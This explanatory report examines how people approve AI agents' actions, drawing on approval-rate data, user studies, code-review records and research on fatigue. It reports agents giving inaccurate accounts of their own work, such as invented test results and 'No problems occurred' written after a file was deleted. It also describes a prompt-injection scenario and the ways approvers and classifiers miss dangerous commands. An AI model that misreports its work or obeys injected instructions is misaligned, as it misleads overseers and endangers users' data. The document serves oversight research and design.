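Flexcube sent payments out by wire unless staff changed the default. According to the bank's manual, they had to enter the wash account in three fields, called FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. The employee who prepared the payment changed only PRINCIPAL. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes a screen on which the user clearly directs the principal to an internal account and overwrites the default instruction. Someone looking at that screen could easily conclude that the money would stay in the bank.

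Citibank required "six-eye" approval for such payments, in which one person entered the payment, a second checked it and a senior manager gave final approval. According to JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed*, all three wrongly believed that changing PRINCIPAL was enough, for reasons that never became clear. The first two repeated the mistake in their emails. The first wrote that the principal was going to the wash account, and the second assured the manager, "Principal set to Wash".

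The bank instead wired the full principal to the lenders, three years early. It discovered the error the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million. The loan was then trading at 20% to 30% of its face value, so they had little hope of being repaid in full otherwise. A trial court let them keep the money. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reports that the appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022 and that Citibank settled with all ten lenders in the dispute that December.

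The three employees knew what Revlon wanted and could inspect the settings, but they misunderstood what the settings did. A line in the approval request such as "Leaving the bank: $894 million in principal, plus interest" would have contradicted the accompanying email. The second and third reviews added little protection because all three people shared the same misunderstanding. A company that adds a second approver to its queue could have the same problem, especially if that person mainly reads the first approver's summary.

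### The agent's own explanation

If an agent misunderstands what a command does, its explanation will probably contain the same misunderstanding. The emails about the wash account have the same weakness.

Explanations are still useful, because a log of commands doesn't contain the agent's reasons. If the agent writes that it is restoring the whole database to repair one table, the approver can see that the plan is excessive. In the second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, one participant found an error because the agent's steps showed that it had never checked whether the person who wrote a review had a child, which the task required. Participants also valued a list of the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

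But in the same study, a sensible-looking process also persuaded people to accept wrong answers, and those who did often wrote that it seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the agent's steps can show that it opened the right page without showing that it misread the price. The study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between the designs, so the ranking is tentative.

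For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's full log and compared it with the log alone. Twelve people judged 48 answers with each design. With the linked checklist, they identified wrong answers faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but judged only two more answers correctly (37 instead of 35). They were also more confident when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the linked checklist and 3.6 with the log alone.

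With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the increase in confidence is barely distinguishable from zero. The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to that increase. The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a tick.

Agents' accounts contain such errors. In the first study, one participant asked Magentic-UI to order food. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In the file incidents where Zhong and colleagues know how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened. Another 11% gave false accounts, such as invented test results. One wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

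The facts in a request should therefore come from a record that the agent doesn't write. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop isn't a meaningful control if that person receives the wrong evidence, and calls for "an independent basis for judgment". For the restore, the software can read the backup's date from the storage system and count the newer orders in the database. The agent's explanation can still appear beside these facts, labelled as its own. If the agent claims that no data will disappear but the count shows 1,312 newer orders, the approver has reason to doubt the agent as well as the request.

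### Explanations that are easy to check

People often accept an AI system's wrong answer even when it comes with an explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that this happens because people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. On this account, an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier.

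In five experiments with a total of 731 people, participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw the path to that exit highlighted.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A written list of the same moves ("left, up, right" and so on) was no better than no explanation, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves.

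Another experiment made wrong suggestions as obvious as possible by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, which supports the idea that people choose how much effort to put into checking.

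The mazes were easier to check than most approval requests because anyone who followed a wrong path could see where it passed through a wall. An agent's explanation can be true and still omit a fact the approver needs to decide. For example, "Restoring from the latest backup" is accurate but doesn't mention the lost orders.

Better displays can help people understand what an agent has done. In a test reported in *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' work, such as which files the agents had produced and where they had spent their time. Participants answered 93% of the questions correctly with a new display and 80% with an existing dashboard, and they were faster with the new display. The test was small, though, and nobody had to approve or deny an action.

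Reviewers may also check diligently but look at the wrong thing. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, though they found defects far more often in some than in others. An approver's reading time or number of clicks is therefore weak evidence of a good review.

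An approval request can reduce this problem by including the comparison that the decision depends on. For the restore, it could show the time of the backup (02:00) beside the time of the newest order (14:03). The approver would then see the twelve-hour gap without having to know to check for it.

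## How people decide on agent requests in practice

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that an approver is careless, and it is even weaker evidence when bad requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests should be denied, a perfect approver approves 99% of the requests, and someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%.

An approver with a rate of 97% has denied 30 of the 1,000 requests. Those 30 may include all 10 bad requests or none of them, so the catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The approval rate limits the catch rate only when bad requests are fairly common:

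catch rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) / share of requests that ought to be denied

An approver who approves 97% of requests denies only 3%. If 5% of requests should be denied, that approver can have caught at most 60% of the bad ones, and if 10% should be denied, at most 30%. To find out how many should be denied, someone has to review a sample of requests independently of the approver.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

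Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August it reported 97%. Anthropic concluded that many users were probably clicking by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts were likely for safe, routine commands.

The company doesn't explain how it counted either figure, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that users became less careful. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or a different mix of people may have been answering. But 97% is a little more worrying because users who write allow rules stop seeing prompts for commands they trust. This should leave a larger share of doubtful commands among the remaining prompts and lower the approval rate.

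Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans. Plans probably deserve rejection more often than single commands do, so the higher rate doesn't prove that users read plans more closely. A plan contains many choices, and a user who dislikes one of them has a reason to reject the whole plan. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work because the agent hasn't started.

### One dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones

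Measuring the catch rate requires showing approvers a request that is known to be bad. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was evaluating. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

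The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. A person checking after the classifier would have added very little here, although people might read more closely if they had fewer prompts to answer.

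Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The example company's approver, who receives 40 requests an hour, would reach 50 requests after an hour and a quarter.

### How much the experiment can show

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used this result to justify making auto mode the default. The test also suited the classifier, which is designed to block obvious dangers. In the company's earlier test on real overreach, where the danger was often less obvious, the classifier missed 17%, compared with 11% here. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, though the low false-alarm rate in the earlier test suggests auto mode's classifier didn't do this.

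The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose and might reasonably have thought that a destructive command could do no real damage. This could have made them more willing to approve requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment.

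The experiment should also have made the testers more careful than usual, because they knew that somebody was evaluating them and the command was clearly dangerous. In ordinary use, an agent's overreach can look like a sensible next step, such as deleting a job with nearly the right name.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that attention weakens with repetition. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous command's position in the sequence. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing the command, and this difference between testers, rather than repetition, would explain part of the fall. The prompts also came one at a time, with no queue of other people's tasks waiting, so the experiment doesn't show how a backlog affects decisions.

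Participants in two smaller studies did much better with ordinary prompts. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they approved every action by hand, and Hossain's reviewers denied 45% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt. But 7 of Yan's 18 actions and half of Hossain's requests were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. People who rarely find anything wrong may stop looking for it. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to how rare bad requests were.

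Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, agreed in August 2026 that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. If the classifier had an independent 89% chance of stopping each dangerous command, at least one in a set of ten would get through about 69% of the time.

Willison wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, especially on prompt injection. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and a human approver would probably also accept the command as routine preparation. He would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that an attacker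 could use to do harm.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

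These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety system flags 10 of every 1,000 sessions with manual approval and 30 with auto mode. Auto mode would then be slightly worse, with 0.72 seriously harmful sessions per 1,000 compared with 0.63 for manual approval. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, so readers can't rule this out.

Users also chose whether to approve actions by hand or use auto mode. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is useful because it involves real projects, but it can't show that switching to auto mode would have prevented the harm.

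### How users avoid prompts

Many users avoid approval prompts by allowing commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a broad rule allowing an interpreter such as Python. The share of users with shell rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Users can also turn off all prompts with what Anthropic calls bypass mode. A quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode, and 62% of users had either used it or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning off the checks.

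An approval rate leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. If people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands when asked, and a quarter of sessions contain no prompts, they stop only about 10% across all sessions. This assumes dangerous commands are equally common in sessions with and without prompts, and it ignores allow rules, which would lower the figure further.

A safer way to avoid prompts is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent cannot reach the rest of the computer. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. Bypass mode needs no configuration, which may explain part of its appeal.

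Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without asking for approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its products. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with at least 750 did so in more than 40%. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

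This suggests that some people watch the agent and stop it when something looks wrong, instead of approving its actions in advance. Like checkpoints, this works only for actions the user can undo.

The figures also don't prove that experience changes people's behaviour. Users who reach 750 sessions probably liked working with the agent from the start, and those who disliked it may have left. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may be users adjusting the software to their preferences.

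### What practitioners say about their own decisions

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permissions. They could choose more than one answer:

| What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
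| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Many practitioners try to save their attention for risky requests. This is sensible when there are too many requests to read in full, but it works only if they notice which ones are risky, and a short command can hide its risk.

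In the survey, 42.1% of respondents sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The survey gives no separate figure for time pressure. In the interviews, one practitioner described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding to test and release the code without reading any of it. Another often approved requests without much thought when hurrying to finish.

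Prompts also take up some of the time that an agent is supposed to save. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Reading a request takes longer than clicking, so a person who already resents the click has a strong incentive to click without reading.

Repetition also changed some people's attitudes. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. About a third of respondents (31.8%) watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. That is reasonable for routine work, but a long record of harmless file edits is weak evidence that the agent will handle its first database deletion correctly.

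These answers are self-reported and may be too favourable. In another part of the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, compared with the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. The volunteers came from the researchers' contacts, social media and online communities, so they may also have cared more about permissions than most users.

### Noticing that an agent has been compromised

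People can feel well prepared and still miss an attack. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour one candidate. In another, a travel agent inflated a competitor's price to steer the user to a different company. Each person completed three of the nine tasks, and the researchers later asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable.

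They also tested three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Share who noticed something |
|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer from the agent | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the user when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

The people counted as having "noticed" include those who answered "unsure". Far fewer could describe the attack correctly. Li and colleagues put this at 2.7%, but they describe it in one place as a share of all participants and in another as a share of those who saw the single notice.

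The comparison between warnings is also uncertain. The methods section describes three groups of about 100 people, but the results section lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. A person who had just seen an alert could also say that something was questionable without having found the attack. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often the warnings would have made people suspicious of a harmless agent.

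The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. For a cover letter, the share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the single notice to 40% with the alert. For travel bookings, where checking meant comparing several details, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped when they made checking much easier.

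Some participants who missed the attack said the warnings had made them trust the system more, because they took the warnings as evidence of good safeguards. An approval gate could have the same effect. A user who sees frequent prompts may assume that the software checks for dangerous actions, when it relies on the user to do so.

About 8% of the people who had felt confident that they could spot problems noticed an attack, compared with about 9% of the others. Li and colleagues also argue that technical experts were more vulnerable than other users, but their evidence is weak. With the single notice, 6.8% of 69 experts and 9.6% of 114 general users noticed something, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, the results give no sign that expertise protected people.

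Participants in this study didn't have to approve or deny any actions, so the 8.6% figure doesn't measure how often people catch bad requests in an approval queue. A permission prompt at least alerts the user that there is a decision to make. But the study shows that people focused on finishing a task can easily miss what the agent does along the way.

### Code review as an approval queue

Code that an agent writes for a team often has to pass a second approval. The developer or the agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the team's shared code. A colleague can then comment on it, ask for changes or approve it before somebody merges it. Pull requests form a shared queue, and companies keep records of them for years. These records are the best available evidence of what happens when agents produce more work than people can review.

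*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

| | Baseline | End of the study |
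|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company also had more developers, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times the baseline, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

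For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 over the same length of time at the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with growth in the number of reviewers.

The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without a comment roughly doubled. This suggests a limit on how much careful review people could do. When more requests arrived, they gave most of the extra ones a quick answer or no review.

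A silent approval isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, because the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing to say. Late in the study, the company also began sending some pull requests through automated review and approval, so part of the fall in human review came from the company's decision rather than from reviewers paying less attention.

Reviewers also don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive human review. They got about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The drop in review therefore seems to come more from the volume of work than from special trust in AI-written code.

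*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code projects at 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the changes, so it may come mainly from a few people who submit a lot of work.

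### Faster merging in open-source projects

Code changes written with AI can also be merged with almost no discussion. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from the same open-source projects over the same period. Of the merged changes that people wrote with an AI agent, 79.0% received no review or comment from another person, compared with 19.8% of those written by people alone.

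The difference was largest for contributors who had no earlier code in the project. Their changes took an average of 3.68 days to merge when they worked without AI and 0.18 days, or about four hours, when they worked with it. One would expect newcomers' work to receive more scrutiny, as it did when they wrote without AI.

Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use agents mainly for easy tasks, which need less review. They also don't report who merged the changes. If some contributors merged their own work, there was no separate approver who could have skimmed it.

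By contrast, projects merged only 55.3% of the changes submitted by the agents' own accounts, and more than 98% of those merged had a comment or review from a person. Perhaps reviewers assume that a person named on a change has already checked the agent's work, and look more closely when no one is named. The study can't test this, because the two groups may also have contained different kinds of changes.

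This distinction may help to explain why *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) seems at first to contradict Gao's result. It also finds that agents' changes were merged faster than people's, but changes from four of the five agents studied received more comments on average. In Gao's data, too, merged changes from agents' own accounts had slightly more comments than those by people alone. Speed by itself is therefore poor evidence of careless approval. Codex's changes were merged fastest, and the paper suggests that people may have given it simpler and better-defined tasks.

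### What flat revert rates show

The share of pull requests at He's company that were reverted, meaning undone after merging, stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline. One might expect that share to rise if reviewers had started to let through many more bad changes. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change.

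The flat share of reverted changes is good evidence against a sudden, obvious collapse in quality. But the company still had more failed changes to deal with. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level as total output rose to 1.8 times.

A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. A security weakness may stay hidden for years. Weaker review could even keep the revert rate low, because fewer people would read the code and might notice such faults. Code that works but is difficult to maintain won't show up in the revert rate either.

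Even if quality did stay the same, there are several possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer had time to find, human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, or developers may have tested their changes more thoroughly before submitting them. To distinguish between these explanations, the company would need to test the reviewers on changes with known faults, or have independent experts examine a random sample of approved changes.

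Like any other approval rate, the merge rate can't show how many of the approved changes were faulty. It fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the share of changes that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more bad changes, or developers may have abandoned more of what their agents produced. Either explanation would mean that not everyone simply approved everything.

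Many other agent actions have no equivalent of a revert that a company could count. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a customer list, and a refund to the wrong account may go unnoticed until someone checks the books. A company that counts only the mistakes it has discovered may think its approvers are doing better than they are.

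## What workload and time pressure do to human reviewers in other fields

People often say approvers who stop reading carefully have "approval fatigue", but the term covers at least five causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, redesigning the approval card won't help someone who has ten seconds for each request, and a break won't help someone who hasn't seen a bad request for months.

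Hospitals have the same difficulty with "alert fatigue". One review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, treats it as a single "unified construct" that includes both ignoring alerts and thinking less carefully about them. That makes it hard to tell what a hospital should change. It is more useful to separate the causes by what each would lead us to expect:

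| Cause | What we would expect to see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time per case | Even a fresh approver misses more when the time for each request is cut | More time per request, or fewer requests |
| Tiredness | Decisions get worse after long or heavy work and recover after rest | Breaks, shorter shifts, relief staff |
| Habituation | A rested approver with plenty of time still pays less attention to a familiar card | Fewer repeats, or cards that change |
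| Rarity of bad cases | Approvers miss a larger share of bad requests when there are fewer of them | More practice with bad requests, and a chance to take back an approval |
| Automation bias | Approvers do worse with wrong advice from a machine than with no advice | Evidence that doesn't come from the machine |

Several of these causes could explain the drop in refusals during Anthropic's test sessions. After 50 prompts, testers were more tired and more used to the prompt than at the start, and they had gone longer without seeing anything dangerous. Research on other professions can separate the causes better, though seldom completely.

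### Patent examiners with less time

A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications for a reason to refuse an application. US law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't give a reason to refuse it must grant the patent. Too little time should therefore lead examiners to grant more patents, not just to make more mistakes in both directions.

The US Patent Office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application, and it gives senior examiners fewer. Each promotion in pay grade cuts the allowance by roughly 10% to 15%. For an artificial intelligence application, a GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours and a GS-14 examiner gets 23.4.

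*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used these promotions to study how review time affects grants. It followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. Examiners' grant rates rose after each promotion. The same examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%.

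The study's design suggests that the shorter time caused much of this increase. It compares the same examiners before and after promotion, so lenient people being promoted can't fully explain the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive better inventions. Examiners also spend different lengths of time in each grade, so the effect of promotion can be separated from that of experience.

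The timing supports the same conclusion. Grant rates jumped when examiners reached GS-14, then fell more than 5 percentage points by the ninth year in that grade. Examiners kept getting pay rises during those years without losing any time per application, so higher pay doesn't explain the jump. Grant rates may have fallen because examiners gradually learned to work within the new time limit.

Obviousness also made up a smaller share of rejections at GS-14 than at GS-7, by about 5 percentage points. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner often has to combine several earlier publications, which takes longer than most other grounds for refusal. The additional patents also seem to have been weaker. Among US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, those granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices, which spend more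 on each application.

The main alternative explanation is that examiners become careless when fewer people check their work. The last two promotions do give examiners more authority to sign their own decisions, but grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, where the formal rules on supervision stayed the same. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may have relaxed their checks informally. They consider this less likely because it wouldn't explain why obviousness rejections fell the most.

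They estimate that the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year, if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7. At a briefing reported in IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), they said doubling examination times would lower the rate by 19 points.

In a proposal published by The Hamilton Project (2023), an economic policy group, they recommend giving patent examiners, especially senior ones, more time per application. They would also limit repeat applications to reduce the backlog. Similarly, the company with 40 agents can give its approver more time per request only if it sends fewer requests or hires more people. Cutting the average review from 75 seconds to 60 makes the queue much shorter, but the patent results suggest that the approver would save some of that time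 by looking less hard for reasons to refuse.

### Hospital staff who speed up and then slow down

The patent study examines a permanent cut in time, while *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) examines how staff in a large US hospital responded when work piled up for a few hours or days. Kc and Terwiesch distinguish load, the share of the hospital's capacity in use, from overwork, how far load had recently exceeded its usual level.

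The first group studied was the staff who move patients around the hospital. Across about 17,000 trips, averaging 12.6 minutes each, a 20% increase in load made trips about 3% faster. But after four hours in which the share of busy staff was ten percentage points above normal, trips took about 0.9% longer. The job involves few decisions that staff could skip, so they probably sped up by working harder, and the later slowdown looks like tiredness.

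The effects were larger in the heart and chest surgery unit, where 2,740 patients stayed an average of 13 days. A 10% rise in load was associated with stays more than two days shorter after adjusting for earlier overwork, and about 0.7 days shorter without that adjustment. Overwork lengthened stays, with a week of load one percentage point above average adding about six hours to a patient's stay.

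Overwork was also associated with more deaths in hospital. When load had been ten percentage points above average in the week before a patient's admission, the risk of death was about 2.2 percentage points higher, against an average of 6.8%. The estimate is imprecise, as the 95% interval for the increase in the odds of death runs from about 7% to about 90%.

By contrast, Kc and Terwiesch found no significant link between current load and deaths in hospital. But higher load led the unit to send patients home earlier, and each day of early discharge raised the odds of dying in the next 30 days by 14%. Because fewer than 1% of patients died in that period, this meant less than one additional death per thousand patients.

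The researchers adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and type of operation, but they couldn't assign busy weeks at random. Results from other hospital studies are less consistent. *Effect of Ambient Workload in the Intensive Care Unit on Mortality* (Mountain et al., 2009) also found that surviving patients left sooner when the unit was fuller, but described the link between workload and patients' outcomes as "variable". Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a study of doctors who treat inpatients, in which heavier workloads went with longer stays and higher costs, but not with more deaths or readmissions.

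Working faster also has a limit. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that as hospitals filled, patients' stays first became longer, then shorter, then longer again once staff could no longer make up for the extra work. The study estimated that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could save the hospitals in its sample up to $138 million over 23 months.

A company can check its approval log for these effects. If approvers decide faster as the queue grows, they are probably responding to time pressure. If they decide more slowly late in a heavy shift, they are more likely tired, and a break or a second approver makes more sense than telling them to hurry. The average number of requests per day would not show this difference, because a steady day and a day with four frantic hours can have the same total.

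### Doctors who see the same alert again

Habituation is harder to detect in ordinary work than in brain-scan studies. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years for *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The clinicians' software displayed about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a flu vaccine) and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

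The study compared two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. If they had too much information to sort through, they should accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. If they instead became used to alerts, they should respond well to a new alert at first and then less and less.

The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower in relative terms for each additional reminder per visit, so one more would take that rate to about 14%. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For every five percentage points added to that share, acceptance was 10% lower.

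The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference. This doesn't rule out an effect of time pressure, because a clinician with an average yearly workload can still be rushed on some afternoons, and the records didn't include how rushed clinicians were at each visit.

Ancker and colleagues also found no general decline in responses to new reminders. Only six reminders had enough data to test, and just one showed an early peak followed by a fall. It was a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by the end of the season.

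This is weak evidence against habituation because the typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have stopped paying attention to them before the new ones appeared. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians probably habituate to some alerts and not others, depending on how often the alerts prove useful.

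Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision. After clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient. If a patient refused a vaccine in March, the clinician may have good reason to dismiss the reminder in May. Nobody checked which overrides were mistakes, so the study can't show how many important alerts clinicians missed.

Its practical suggestion, to stop showing the same person the same alert about the same patient, is still useful. In another study it cites, a hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, and the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. The equivalent for agents is to find requests that approvers have already answered. If an agent proposes the same refund three times after a denial, the third request should show the earlier answers, or the software should stop the agent from asking again.

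A good alert can fail because it appears at the wrong time. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. A programmer who gets an approval prompt while typing may do the same.

### Missing what is rarely there

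An approver can also miss bad requests because there are so few of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for targets in cluttered pictures, somewhat like an airport screener looking for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment to find out whether people had failed to see the targets or had answered too quickly. Twenty people looked for tools such as hammers among toys, clothes and other objects. Ten of them could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next picture.

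| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The last two columns show the same ten people. They noticed many of their own mistakes just after making them, and 94.4% of their corrections were for tools they had missed. People who couldn't correct their answers also slowed down after a miss, although nobody told them about it. They seem to have got used to answering "no tool" and pressed the key before they could stop themselves.

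In one experiment, ten people who could correct their responses missed 4% of targets when targets were common and 10% when they were rare. The rise wasn't statistically significant, and Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity doesn't raise the miss rate when people can correct themselves. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect.

The finding suggests that an approval queue could hold an approved action for a few seconds so that the approver can take the approval back. This would help someone who realizes right after clicking "approve" that the file was the customer backup, but not someone who never understood what the command would do.

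Making people wait before they answer may be less effective. Fleck and Mitroff describe a later experiment by Wolfe's group that penalised very fast answers, but people still missed many rare targets. They may have avoided the penalty by delaying starting their search instead of searching for longer. An approver might likewise wait idly until the approval button becomes active.

People searching for many kinds of target are also more likely to miss the rare kinds. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An approver who regularly catches refunds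 for the wrong amount may therefore still miss a rare request that would publish the customer list.

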